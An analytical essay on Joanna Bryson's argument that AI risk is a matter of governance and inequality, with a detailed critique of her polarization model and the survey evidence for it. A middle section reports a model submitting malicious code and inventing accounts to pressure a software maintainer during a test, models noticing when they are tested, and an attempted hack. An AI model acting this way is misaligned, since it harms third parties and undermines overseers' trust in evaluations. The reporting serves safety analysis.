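# Joanna Bryson on AI, inequality and political polarization

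## Bryson's claim that the danger lies in wealth and power, not in machine ambition

Joanna Bryson researches natural and artificial intelligence and has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a university of governance in Berlin, since February 2020. She has two degrees in psychology (Chicago and Edinburgh) and two in AI (Edinburgh and MIT). From 2002 until she moved to Berlin, she taught computer science at the University of Bath, where she founded the AI research group. She has also held a visiting position at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Bryson writes on her website that she became interested in ethics during her doctoral work on engineering AI systems, when she saw how much confusion human-like AI caused. The title of her first ethics paper, *Just Another Artifact* (1998), is still a fair summary of her position.

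Bryson became interested in inequality later, after someone asked her on live television whether AI was increasing it. Bryson (2020), in *Posts in 2020*, recalls thinking that she had better find out. She learned from a talk by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that inequality and polarization correlate. She says this has been her main research focus since 2016, and she, McCarty and Alexander Stewart published a model of the connection in 2020.

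Inequality is how unevenly income or wealth is spread across a population. A country may have fairly even incomes while a few families own most of the land and shares. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people, taken over all possible pairs, divided by twice the mean. If half of a large population has nothing and the other half shares everything equally, the average gap equals the mean, so the coefficient is 0.5. Redistribution means moving income or wealth between people through taxes, transfers and public services.

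Political polarization is the division of a society or its parties into camps that do not cooperate. Affective polarization is a narrower term for how much more warmly people in surveys rate their own party than the opposing one.

### The argument from design

Bryson (2019) makes the case most fully in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, a chapter she finished in October 2018 and based partly on material she had given the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries, in 2017. The chapter begins by defining intelligence as an ability "to do the right thing at the right time" when inaction would be worse. An agent must be able to perceive a context, to act, and to associate contexts with actions. By this definition, a thermostat is intelligent, and so is a plant that turns towards the light. She calls a system cognitive if it can also learn new associations. She deliberately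 limits the definition of intelligence to competence at turning contexts into actions, leaving out the motives that humans happen to have as well.

She argues that those motives come from evolution. People want to be accepted by their group, to gain standing within it and to beat rival groups, because they descend from animals that survived by social strategies. "No amount of intelligence in itself necessitates social competitiveness," she writes, and even among humans such motives vary. An artefact has no such ancestry, and the people who build it choose what it can sense, store and do. Even a random-number generator is in a system because an engineer chose to put it there. She thinks this holds for machine learning too, because someone must connect a data source to a representation before any learning can start. She also notes that machines already outdid people at arithmetic, chess, Go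 and lip-reading when she wrote, and that none of this had led to machine ambition.

She then turns to artificial general intelligence, a phrase that in her view conflates two ideas, a machine that can learn anything and a machine that resembles a human. She calls both myths. She argues from combinatorics that no machine can learn everything. An agent with 100 possible actions has 100², or 10,000, two-step plans and 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, ten-step plans, and no intelligence can search a space that large exhaustively. She also says that even very powerful AI would not resemble a human, because its motivations and reward functions would be quite different from ours. The combinatorial point is correct but supports less than she claims, because a system that could not solve every problem would still be dangerous if it planned better than people where the two came into conflict.

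Bryson is more sympathetic to the idea of superintelligence, which she defines as a system that learns how to learn and so improves at a growing rate. Futurists fear that such a system would advance beyond human understanding and develop subgoals nobody wanted. Her examples, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are a chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night and a filing robot that turns the planet into paperclips. She calls both "ludicrous" because people design AI systems. No one has ever written a chess program that represents any resource off the board, except perhaps time, or that can fire a gun.

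Bryson does, however, regard the runaway growth itself as real and well under way. She calls it "an excellent description of human culture" since people began to write, which she dates to 10,000 years ago. Nobody carefully designed that process, and its unintended results include global warming and the loss of species. Corporations and governments are part of it. She borrows the idea that such organizations are a kind of AI from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and she grants that a corporation may well seek to dominate. She attributes this to the humans inside it and to the "undisciplined, evolutionary means" by which it grows. She concludes that superintelligence is a real problem that human societies already have, and that the remedy is better government of the large systems people have made.

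### How high she ranks inequality

In the 2019 chapter, Bryson treats inequality as one concern among several, not as the central risk of AI. She calls the problem of living sustainably and reversing the collapse of biodiversity "perhaps the greatest threat". She also credits digital technology with helping to massively reduce extreme poverty and global inequality, for example by letting farmers look up fair prices and weather forecasts. She denies that inequality is peculiar to AI, since similar trends appeared in the late 1800s, and says only that information technology "may well be" the main technology contributing to it now.

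The distinctive problem Bryson sees in digital technology is the loss of privacy. Firms and states can keep long-term records on almost everyone and search them for patterns, so people can no longer count on going unnoticed. This makes them easier to predict, and therefore to manipulate, and exposes them to persecution. She warns that AI makes it "spectacularly easy" for a government to pick out a group it has decided to target.

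Her ranking in 2026 is a little firmer. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, a blog post of 13 September, Bryson (2026) lists two crises as notably under way: sustainability, and "inequality so extreme that governments have difficulty regulating corporations". Extreme inequality is bad for the poor, but as she describes it, it also weakens government, which she relies on to deal with everything else. That is the best reason to give inequality special weight in her thinking, and it concerns power as much as income.

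### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Bryson's argument about artefacts has barely changed. In Gulan's interview *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified* (2026), she says it is not useful to think of AI as "any kind of actor". She thinks people should be terrified that a government might be able to cut off their devices or the upgrades those devices need. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (May 2026), she wrote that a manufactured and easily copied thing, if given responsibility, would become "just a vector of power for capital". The announcement of her 25 September talk, Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, puts the same idea more mildly: AI systems "express capital and existing human culture, not personality", and careless use of them has created "power-transferring dependencies".

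Bryson (2026), in *Posts in 2026*, calls it a myth that AI is necessarily opaque, because its makers can adopt transparency as a design criterion. She and the doctoral student Chris Schmitz propose that public offices keep clear human lines of accountability, ensure that staff who work with an AI system can verify that it functions correctly, and keep AI out of any place where it would damage the office's legitimacy or stewardship. Bryson (2025), in *Posts in 2025*, also describes the European Union's AI Act as "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

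Bill Gates published an essay on AI in the summer of 2026 that touched on a credible plan for slowing the technology down. Bryson (2026) wrote a hurried reply on her blog, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*. She suggested charging corporations "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use, and dismissed the idea of AI working for AI as incoherent. In the September post, two weeks later, she gave her shortest statement of the whole position, writing that AI "is not a good name for our problems", which are "problems of governance".

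### A forecast that failed

One prediction in the 2019 chapter now looks wrong. Bryson attributed much of AI's recent growth to machine learning that mines discoveries already made by people and nature. She expected this strategy "to soon plateau", when machines and humans would share the same, still-expanding boundary of knowledge. By 2026 AI systems were expanding that boundary themselves. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

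A defender could argue, with some justification, that she predicted a limit for one strategy, mining, and not for AI as a whole. In the same chapter, she says that searching with many processors at once works well if one can divide the problem, and can recognize and communicate a solution once it is found. Mathematics fits this description unusually well, because a proof-checking program can confirm a correct proof mechanically. The discoveries of 2026 are therefore compatible with her theory of computation, but not with her expectation of an early levelling-off, which was part of her argument that AI's limits would resemble ours. They also fit poorly with her May 2023 blog post, *Generative AI is a magic 8 ball, not AGI*, where she said that large language models would always, by nature, be like that fortune-telling toy.

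### Goals that nobody designed

The harder objection is that a machine could seek power without an evolved love of status. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on "get more control" as a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. Money, access and freedom from interruption help with most tasks, so a system that has a long task and plans well enough may seek them as means. Bryson's point that the urge to dominate comes from our evolutionary history does not answer this argument, which does not depend on the machine having such an urge.

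Bryson's main answer concerns architecture. A chess program has no representation of the off switch and no gun. This is a good answer for chess programs, but developers now give general-purpose models access to the web, tools for writing and running code, and training text that covers nearly every subject, including off switches. Developers also design the training procedure without designing every disposition it produces. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well, and a habit that helps the score can survive whether or not anyone wanted it. Bryson accepts that something similar happens in corporations, which in her account acquire a drive to dominate partly through a process that nobody disciplined. It is not obvious why she should rule it out for a trained network.

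A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, now provides evidence on this point. During the test, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

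Bryson's view can account for much of this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. People made those decisions, and people trained the model. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson argues that intelligence is an attribute of an agent, not an agent in itself, and that human justice cannot dissuade an artefact. On this view, the maintainer's complaint would be against the institute and the company, and blaming Mythos would achieve nothing. The company also could not excuse itself by saying that it did not understand its own neural network. In 2019 Bryson compared this to bookkeeping, where a firm is responsible for its accounts but does not have to explain its accountants' synapses.

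Her view cannot explain the conduct itself. In 2019 she wrote that a system will not learn human-like social behaviour, such as seeking to dominate, unless people design it with human-like goals and social capacities. Inventing people in order to pressure a stranger is very human social behaviour, and Anthropic, which called the episode "a severe form of dishonesty", clearly had not set out to produce it. She might reply that the model picked this up from human text, which would fit her claim that AI expresses existing culture. That is probably her best reply, but it concedes that a system can acquire harmful ways of acting from its training data without anyone having chosen them.

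The incident does not show that Mythos wanted power, but "rogue" can have a plainer meaning. AIhub (2026) asked several AI researchers about the word after an OpenAI model's attempted hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University accepted it "in some sense", and compared the case to a program that its user cannot stop before it damages the file system. Loss of control in that sense requires no ambition, so Bryson could accept it without giving up her claims about apes and evolution. The danger would still come from the machine's behaviour, and not only from its owner's intentions.

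The size of that danger is uncertain. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims their developers did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review gives some support to Bryson's refusal to expect a machine takeover soon, but not to her reason, which was that artefacts lack the motives. Limited capability is a much less lasting reassurance than a lack of motives, given how fast capabilities grew in 2026.

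Bryson had by then dismissed the institute. In her September post, she complained that the technology industry had "bamboozled" Britain into paying £100 million a year for industry lobbyists there. But industry lobbyists seem unlikely to publish an account of a leading company's model attacking a real project, and her complaint does not address the findings.

Her claim about wealth and power does not depend on winning this argument. A model may develop dangerous behavior in training and still make its owners very rich, and a government too weak to tax those owners will probably be too weak to make them test their products properly. The two worries compete for attention more than they contradict each other. But the economic claim then needs economic and political evidence, because even if Bryson could show that machines lack ambition, that would not establish whether inequality divides a society.

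## How the 2020 model links economic hardship to polarization

*Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2020), published in *Science Advances*, presents a mathematical model in which economic hardship splits a population and the split outlasts the hardship. Bryson began the research on sabbatical at Princeton, according to the University of Bath's *Study offers insights into why inequality and economic decline drive polarisation*. The published model is the work of Alexander Stewart, a mathematical biologist, and Bryson writes in a post about the research that it "is entirely Alex". She replicated it with an agent-based model, which simulates each person separately, but found that version harder to analyse. The model does not include AI, so it bears on whether inequality divides people but not on whether technology makes them unequal.

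### Safe partners and rewarding partners

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy those who do well. Each person repeatedly chooses someone to deal with. Her strategy is a single number, p, the probability that she picks a member of her own group (in-group interaction) rather than the other group (out-group interaction). Polarization in this model means a preference for one's own group. It is highest when everyone has p = 1 and lowest when everyone has p = 0.

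In the model, an interaction either succeeds and yields a benefit or fails and yields nothing. The probability of success and the benefit are qᵢ and Bᵢ for in-group interactions, and qₒ and Bₒ for out-group interactions. Stewart and colleagues assume that out-group interactions yield more when they succeed (Bₒ > Bᵢ), because people who differ pool a wider range of knowledge, but that they fail more often (qₒ < qᵢ), because strangers find it harder to coordinate. In their main example, an in-group interaction always succeeds and yields 0.5, while an out-group interaction succeeds 60% of the time and yields 1 when it does.

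The average benefit is therefore 0.5 from one's own group and 0.6 from outsiders. If people cared only about the average, they would always choose outsiders, in good times and bad.

### How hardship changes the choice

People near the edge of poverty care about more than the average, because a run of bad luck can ruin them. Stewart and colleagues capture this with an S-shaped utility function. Suppose someone has n interactions, of which lᵢ in-group and lₒ out-group ones succeed. Let T = lᵢBᵢ + lₒBₒ + nθ, where θ is the quality of the economic environment. Her utility is then

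w = [e^(hT/n) / (1 + e^(hT/n))] × (1 + αT)

The first factor rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as T passes zero, and h sets how steep the rise is. The second factor adds a small, steady gain for each further unit of benefit, at a rate α. The authors compare the drop below zero to a person falling under the poverty line or an organization becoming insolvent. A high θ keeps everyone well above the drop, while a negative θ means that people must earn enough benefit to rise above it.

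With the paper's values of n = 5, h = 10 and α = 0.02, the formula gives the following average utilities for someone who always chooses one kind of partner, when partners never refuse. These figures are illustrative calculations that do not appear in the paper.

| Economic environment | Always in-group | Always out-group |
|---|---|---|
| Good (θ = 1) | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Strained (θ = −0.2) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
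| Very poor (θ = −0.7) | 0.12 | 0.37 |

In the good economy, a person stays far above the drop even if all five approaches to outsiders fail, so the out-group is the better choice because its average is higher. In the strained economy, someone who chooses the in-group is sure of T = 1.5, which is comfortably safe. Someone who chooses the out-group has a higher average T of 2, but also a 9% chance of no more than one success in five, which would leave her at or below the threshold. That small chance of disaster outweighs the extra average benefit. Preferring a safer option to one that is better on average but can fail is called risk aversion, and here it comes entirely from the shape of the curve, without any change in people's taste for risk.

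In the very poor economy, interacting with outsiders becomes the better strategy again. Five safe interactions are certain to leave a person below the threshold, but she has a 34% chance of getting over it by succeeding in at least four of five interactions with outsiders. Stewart and colleagues call this "gambling for redemption". With their parameter values, always staying in the group is the better of the two strategies only when θ is between about −0.34 and about 0.03. Hardship therefore favours caution only within this range, and people below it have little to lose.

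Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) tested a similar S-shaped curve on 472 adults in France and Britain, who answered monthly surveys for up to a year. Participants chose between a hypothetical 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum that rose from €100 to €700. They took fewer gambles as they felt less secure about their home, their job and their risk of destitution, but more when they felt least secure. The pattern did not appear when the researchers measured resources objectively, by comparing income with unavoidable costs. That test may have been weak, since income fell short of those costs in only 1.6% of cases. The study makes the curve more plausible, but it did not test whether cautious people also avoid outsiders, the step that matters most for polarization.

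People in the model do not work out any of these utilities. They copy. At each step, one person chosen at random looks at another and may adopt that person's p. The published formula for this has a sign slip that would make failure more attractive than success, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear: people copy the more successful strategy more often. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, the source of the rule, give it with the correct sign. In their version the probability that person f copies person g is

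1 / (1 + e^(−σ(w_g − w_f)))

where σ measures how strongly success counts. With the paper's σ of 10, a person copies someone whose utility is 0.02 higher about 55% of the time, and someone whose utility is 0.25 higher about 92% of the time. Small advantages therefore spread slowly and with a good deal of chance. Now and then someone also tries a slightly different p of her own accord.

### When partners can refuse

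Without a further assumption, polarization in the model would end when the economy recovered, because each environment has one best strategy and people would drift back to it. The split becomes lasting when Stewart and colleagues also assume that out-group members may refuse to interact, and refuse more often the more they prefer their own group. In-group members always accept. An out-group interaction therefore succeeds with probability qₒ(1 − p), where p is the strategy of the person approached.

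In a good economy, where average payoffs determine success, an out-group interaction is now worth 0.6(1 − p) on average, compared with 0.5 for an in-group one. The out-group interaction is therefore better only when the others' p is below about 0.17. If most people are more open than that, openness brings higher payoffs and spreads. If they are less open, out-group interactions fail so often that people learn to stay with their own group, and their refusals make success even less likely for anyone still trying.

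This is bistability, meaning that two states can each sustain themselves under the same conditions, and which one holds depends on the population's history. The preprint *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2018) derives the general tipping point for extreme environments, p* = 1 − qᵢBᵢ/(qₒBₒ), and shows that it is unstable, so a population slightly to either side moves away from it. Traulsen and colleagues describe the same structure in the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

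A recession can push a population over the tipping point. Suppose everyone starts open. As θ falls towards zero, the cautious begin to do slightly better even though outsiders are still willing, and others copy them. Refusals then become more common, which makes caution more advantageous. By the time the economy recovers, p may be close to 1, and the recovery alone won't bring it down.

Under the same formula, when everyone else has p = 1 and θ is back at 1, a person who approaches only outsiders fails every time and ends with a utility of 1.10, while her neighbours get 1.15. People who copy success will not copy her. Out-group contact gives the higher utility only if more than five-sixths of the other group are already fully open. Everyone would be better off if all switched together, but nobody gains by switching first, even in desperate conditions. At θ = −0.7, someone who approaches outsiders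 when all of them refuse gets almost nothing, compared with 0.12 for staying within her own group.

With these values, a population trapped in polarization gets an average benefit of 0.5 from each interaction instead of 0.6, a loss of one sixth. In a prosperous economy this lowers utility by only about 1%, because the utility curve is nearly flat there. The model gives a clear reason for polarization to last, but weaker grounds for thinking that the economic loss alone would be severe in good times.

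To check this reasoning, Stewart and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 split into two equal groups and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They let θ fall and then rise again. When partners could refuse, polarization rose as θ fell and stayed high after the environment became favourable again.

They conclude that escaping polarization would require a large part of the population to change at once, and suggest that an outside shock such as a war might coordinate people by reviving a shared national identity. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) supports the point that enough people must change. It shows that a planner who wants to move a population to the best outcome must change the risk attitudes of enough people, and cannot make up a shortfall by changing a few people more intensely. In its model, everyone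 faces the same payoffs and agrees on the best outcome, but some people are more averse to risk than others. In one example, the 30% of the population who seek risk settle on the action that could give everyone a payoff of 4, while the cautious 70% stay with the safer one. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 they would get if everyone played safe. The difference in risk attitudes is enough to cause this split without a recession. Unlike the 2020 model, the paper uses "polarized" to mean that two sub-populations choose different actions, without either avoiding the other.

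### Inequality in a stable economy

Hardship can also affect most people while the average economy stays the same. Stewart and colleagues model this by making a fixed share of the population wealthy, 10% in their simulation, and giving the two classes different environments. The poorer 90% experience θ₀ − θ_g, where θ₀ is the average environment and θ_g is the strength of inequality. The wealthy experience θ₀ + 9θ_g, which keeps the average at θ₀. The Gini coefficient of the environment is then 0.9 × θ_g/θ₀. The environment represents material circumstances in general, and the model does not separate income from wealth.

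As θ_g rises, the poorer majority moves towards the range where caution is the better strategy. The wealthy don't face this pressure directly, but they need willing partners. Both groups include rich and poor people. If the poorer 90% refuse all outsiders, a wealthy person's approach to the other group succeeds about 6% of the time instead of 60%, so she too does better within her own group. In a good economy, if a stressed minority of just over one-sixth refused every approach from outsiders, out-group contact would become the worse choice for everyone else.

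In the simulation, inequality rose and fell in a wave. As inequality rose, polarization increased sharply and the average benefit from interactions dropped, and that benefit did not fully recover when inequality disappeared. The authors report the same result when the wealthy are a much smaller share of the population, and when the average environment improves while inequality grows. The last case matters for Bryson's argument because digital technology could make a country richer on average while leaving most of its people less secure.

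The printed settings of this simulation do not fit the explanation well, however. The average θ₀ is 1.5 and θ_g rises only to 1.1, so the poorer majority never falls below θ = 0.4. By the paper's formula, someone at that level still does slightly better with willing outsiders than with her own group, 1.10 against 1.09. The preprint's table of default values instead gives θ₀ as between 0 and 1. An average of 1 would take the poor down to −0.1, where staying with her own group is the better choice. The same table lists a gentler utility curve (h = 2) than the figures do, so a misprint is quite possible. The copying rule is also a problem, because the wealthy have higher utility whatever they do, so their habits should spread more easily than those of the poor. There is still good reason to expect a large stressed group to draw the rest into the same behavior, but the inequality result is less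 secure than the one about decline.

### What the result rests on

The model's central assumption is that outsiders are riskier but more rewarding partners. If interacting with outsiders brought a smaller average benefit as well as failing more often, people would lose nothing by staying within their group, and there would be no trap. If it brought a much larger benefit, the population might never polarize. In the preprint, Stewart and colleagues lower the in-group benefit from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes outsiders three times as valuable on average as in-group partners. A population that starts open then stays open in every environment they tried.

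Dealing with outsiders also becomes less risky the more often someone does it, because good and bad results average out. Over five hundred interactions, the risk nearly disappears. When out-group contact is worth 20% more, as in the main example, high polarization takes hold only if people have fewer than about ten interactions before they reconsider their strategy, or fewer than about fifty if the drop in utility is very steep. When the advantage is only 2%, it can take hold even with hundreds of interactions. The model therefore suits rare, important decisions, such as whom to go into business with, better than everyday contact.

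Other modelling choices seem less critical. The shift towards caution also appears with simpler curves that bend steadily downwards, although gambling at the bottom does not. People in the model copy successful people from either group, which makes polarization harder to sustain. If they copied only their own group, an open strategy would have more trouble spreading to both groups.

The model leaves out much of politics, including parties, media and technology. The two groups are the same size and have the same prospects, so neither is a minority and neither dominates. Inequality and decline come from outside the model, and a population that stops trading across groups does not damage its own economy, although the authors expect that it would in reality. People in the model stop dealing with outsiders but do not hate them, so the reader has to supply the step from there to hostility between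 political camps. The authors tried to connect the two with a survey comparison of US states. In an interview with Dolan (2020), in *New research shows how economic inequality can provoke polarization*, Stewart said that the model describes "one particular mechanism" and that the real world is much messier. He also said that polarization is harder to reverse than to prevent, which is why the paper recommends a social safety net.

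At least one later model reaches a similar result. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (2024) starts from indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a good reputation for helping others. Economic inequality also increases discrimination against out-groups in this model, even when no new intolerant individuals appear. Redistribution can prevent this if it reduces inequality and comes before intolerant people have spread through any group. The link does not depend on Stewart's utility curve, which is reassuring, but both results still depend on their models' assumptions.

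### Fear of loss or competition for resources

The older explanation for conflict in hard times is realistic conflict theory, which holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something scarce. Its best-known demonstration is a 1954 experiment at a summer camp in Oklahoma, where Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif split 22 boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon became hostile to each other, but tasks that needed everyone's cooperation later reduced the hostility.

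In Stewart's model, people do not compete for a prize, so one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. They withdraw from outsiders because a failed deal has become too dangerous. Stewart and colleagues point out that competition and this kind of withdrawal can happen at once and reinforce each other. They present their work as a way to reconcile two accounts of populism, one based on economic anxiety and the other on racial or national identity, since economic stress could open up existing group divisions. McCarty also argues for reconciling the two in the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Polarization Increases with Economic Decline, Becoming Cripplingly Contagious* (2020), where he calls the debate over which is to blame "unproductive".

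In the preprint, the authors also claim an advantage over realistic conflict theory, which critics have faulted for not explaining why people favour their own group. They argue that people do so because dealings within the group are safer. But the model assumes this greater safety, so it explains why the preference grows in hard times, not where it comes from.

The two theories make some different predictions. If competition is the cause, hostility should ease once there is enough for everyone, but in Stewart's model avoidance can continue long after the shortage ends. Competition should also be fiercest in extreme poverty, whereas in the model people already below the threshold may have good reason to risk dealing with outsiders, as long as enough outsiders are still willing to deal with them.

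## What surveys and history show about inequality, polarization and technology

Bryson's argument depends on two causal links, from technology to inequality and from inequality to political polarization. "Polarization under Rising Inequality and Economic Decline", the 2020 paper that presents the model, looks for signs of the second link in American survey data.

### Party dislike in unequal states

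Stewart and colleagues compared US states at the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. They used two large surveys, the American National Election Study and the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, in which people rate each major party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each state, they averaged the gap between each person's two ratings and compared that average with the state's Gini coefficient for income.

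States with more unequal incomes were more polarized. With all three elections pooled, the correlation had a t-statistic of 5.2. (This is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call values above about 2 significant.) The t-statistic was 4.4 in a second version that gave each election its own baseline, so that a nationwide rise in inequality could not produce the result. The authors call this a two-way fixed-effects model, but as they describe it, the states have no baselines of their own. It therefore compares unequal states with more equal ones and does not test whether a state becomes more polarized as it becomes more unequal.

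Some of the state averages are based on very few respondents. The figure of 4.4 already excludes states with fewer than ten respondents in an election. When the authors also excluded states with fewer than fifty, the figure fell to 2.1, though part of that drop must come from having fewer states to compare.

They also ran the analysis on 13,045 individual respondents. In 2016 the Gini coefficient was 0.43 in Utah and 0.51 in New York, and they estimate that a gap of that size goes with a difference of about 0.05 on a polarization scale from 0 to 1. White and non-white respondents differed by 0.04, and each step on a six-point education scale added about 0.01. They acknowledge that race and education matter as much as inequality or more. All the variables together explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals. The state's unemployment rate made no detectable difference, which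 is a problem for a theory that hardship causes polarization.

Party loyalty affects whom people deal with. Stewart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose between job candidates whose party, race and qualifications varied at random. Partisans picked the candidate from their own party 80% of the time, often even when that candidate was less qualified.

But a correlation between states cannot show that fear of failed dealings is the cause. The surveys did not record how close people were to ruin or whether they had changed whom they associated with. Competition for jobs or resentment of the rich could produce the same correlation. If polarization outlasts its cause, as the model predicts, a state's current inequality need not match its current polarization. A proper test would follow the same people through a loss of income and a recovery, and record whom they worked and traded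 with at each stage. *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (2021) extends the model to mass political polarization but keeps the assumption that outsiders are the riskier partners.

### Comparisons between countries

Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, analysed 76 election surveys from 20 Western democracies between 1996 and 2015. They measured how much partisans disliked the other parties on a scale from 0 to 10, giving larger parties more weight. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of income, scaled from 0 to 100.

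More unequal countries had more hostile partisans. Each extra Gini point was associated with 0.069 points more dislike, or 0.055 after the authors controlled for the electoral system, so moving from a fairly equal country (25.4) to a fairly unequal one (33.8) predicts about half a point more dislike. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate became negative (−0.058) and fell just short of statistical significance. The authors reasonably put little weight on this estimate, because inequality barely changes within a country over such a period, and it does not show that inequality reduces hostility. But Bryson's argument is about what happens as a society becomes more unequal, and the study does not support it. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as showing a correlation "over time", but the working paper does not support that claim.

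Unemployment was a much better predictor of dislike than inequality. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.065 to 0.070 points more dislike in every version of the analysis, including the one that compared countries with themselves over time. In Greece, unemployment rose from 9.6% to 24.4% between the elections of 2009 and 2012. The estimate implies a rise in dislike of about one point, and the actual scores rose from 6.55 to 7.85. These results support the model's account of economic decline more than its account of inequality. They do not test its most distinctive prediction, that hostility stays high after jobs return, because the analysis used the same coefficient for rises and falls in unemployment.

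Of the 20 countries in the sample, the United States had the highest inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 37.7 in 2012, but ranked only eighth for dislike. In a later book, Gidron, Adams and Horne also conclude that American hostility is not extreme, although it has grown faster since the mid-1990s than in most other Western countries.

Longer trends support the claim less well. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from 12 OECD countries over about four decades. In the United States, the average gap between partisans' ratings of the two parties grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The trend was an increase of 5.6 points a decade, the steepest of the 12 countries. Polarization also rose in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, but fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

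The authors then tested whether polarization had risen most where inequality had, and found a weak or negative association, depending on the measure of inequality. Rising polarization was most clearly associated with polarization among politicians (p = 0.011), followed by growth in the non-white share of the population (p = 0.052). With only twelve countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, and a straight-line trend could miss a sudden jump of the kind the model describes. Still, if inequality were the main cause of party hatred across rich countries, one would expect some sign of it here.

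### A century of votes in Congress

Bryson was first drawn to the subject by the long American record of inequality and polarization. In *Polarized America*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2006) found that income inequality and polarization fell together from 1913 to 1957 and rose together from 1977. They used roll-call votes to place legislators close together if they usually voted the same way, and measured polarization as the distance between the parties' averages. Their measure therefore describes politicians, whereas the model describes ordinary people choosing partners.

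The correlations are very high. McCarty (2018), in a lecture that updated the book, gave 0.95 for House polarization and the Gini coefficient of family income since 1947. For the income share of the top 1%, which goes back to 1913, he gave 0.67, but 0.91 when he compared it with polarization 12 years earlier. Liberty Street Economics (2014), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported the same pattern for 1913 to 2012:

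| Polarization measured | Correlation with top 1% share, House | Correlation with top 1% share, Senate |
|---|---|---|
| In the same year | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Five years earlier | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Ten years earlier | 0.91 | 0.72 |

This order doesn't fit a simple account in which inequality comes first. McCarty's explanation is that polarized parties block each other's laws, so social benefits lose value, government fails to respond to economic shocks, and inequality grows. He thinks inequality also increases polarization, and calls the whole process a "dance". Bryson accepts in her 2019 chapter that either can lead the other.

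A sceptic might reasonably distrust the high correlations between inequality and polarization, because a hundred years of data contain only one long fall and one long rise. Anything else that fell and then rose over that period will correlate with both, as immigration does (0.68 with polarization). Economists also dispute how far top incomes have risen. Under one set of assumptions about income missing from tax returns, the top 1%'s share of after-tax income has grown by only about one percentage point since the 1970s.

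In *Unequal Incomes and Partisan Replacement*, Eldes, McCarty and colleagues (2026) later looked for firmer causal evidence in state legislatures from 1993 to 2022. Polarization might change a state's inequality, so they built a substitute measure that state politics could not easily affect. They took each state's income distribution in 1990 and let each percentile grow at the national rate for people at that level. A state with many people in the fast-growing parts of the distribution would become more unequal in this simulation, whatever its legislature did. They used this simulated inequality to isolate the part of the actual change that came from national trends.

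By this method, inequality had a large effect on the distance between the parties, with a coefficient of 1.54. A rise of 0.019 in the Gini coefficient, one standard deviation within a state, would widen the distance by 0.029, about 5% of the average increase over the whole period. The effect came mainly through elections in which Republicans replaced moderate Democrats, which left the remaining Democrats further left and the legislature as a whole further right.

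This is the best causal evidence for Bryson's second link, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the estimate. First, an ordinary regression on the same data gave 0.04, about a fortieth of the size. The authors suggest that errors in measuring inequality and the movement of households between states may explain such a gap. If measurement error alone explained it, the point estimates would imply that almost none of the recorded change in inequality was real. Second, Republicans were replacing conservative Democrats in the South for reasons that go back to the civil rights era, and the authors' own example, Arkansas, is a Southern state. They address this by allowing each state its own trend and by showing that inequality at the start does not predict later changes in polarization. That helps, although a realignment need not follow a steady trend.

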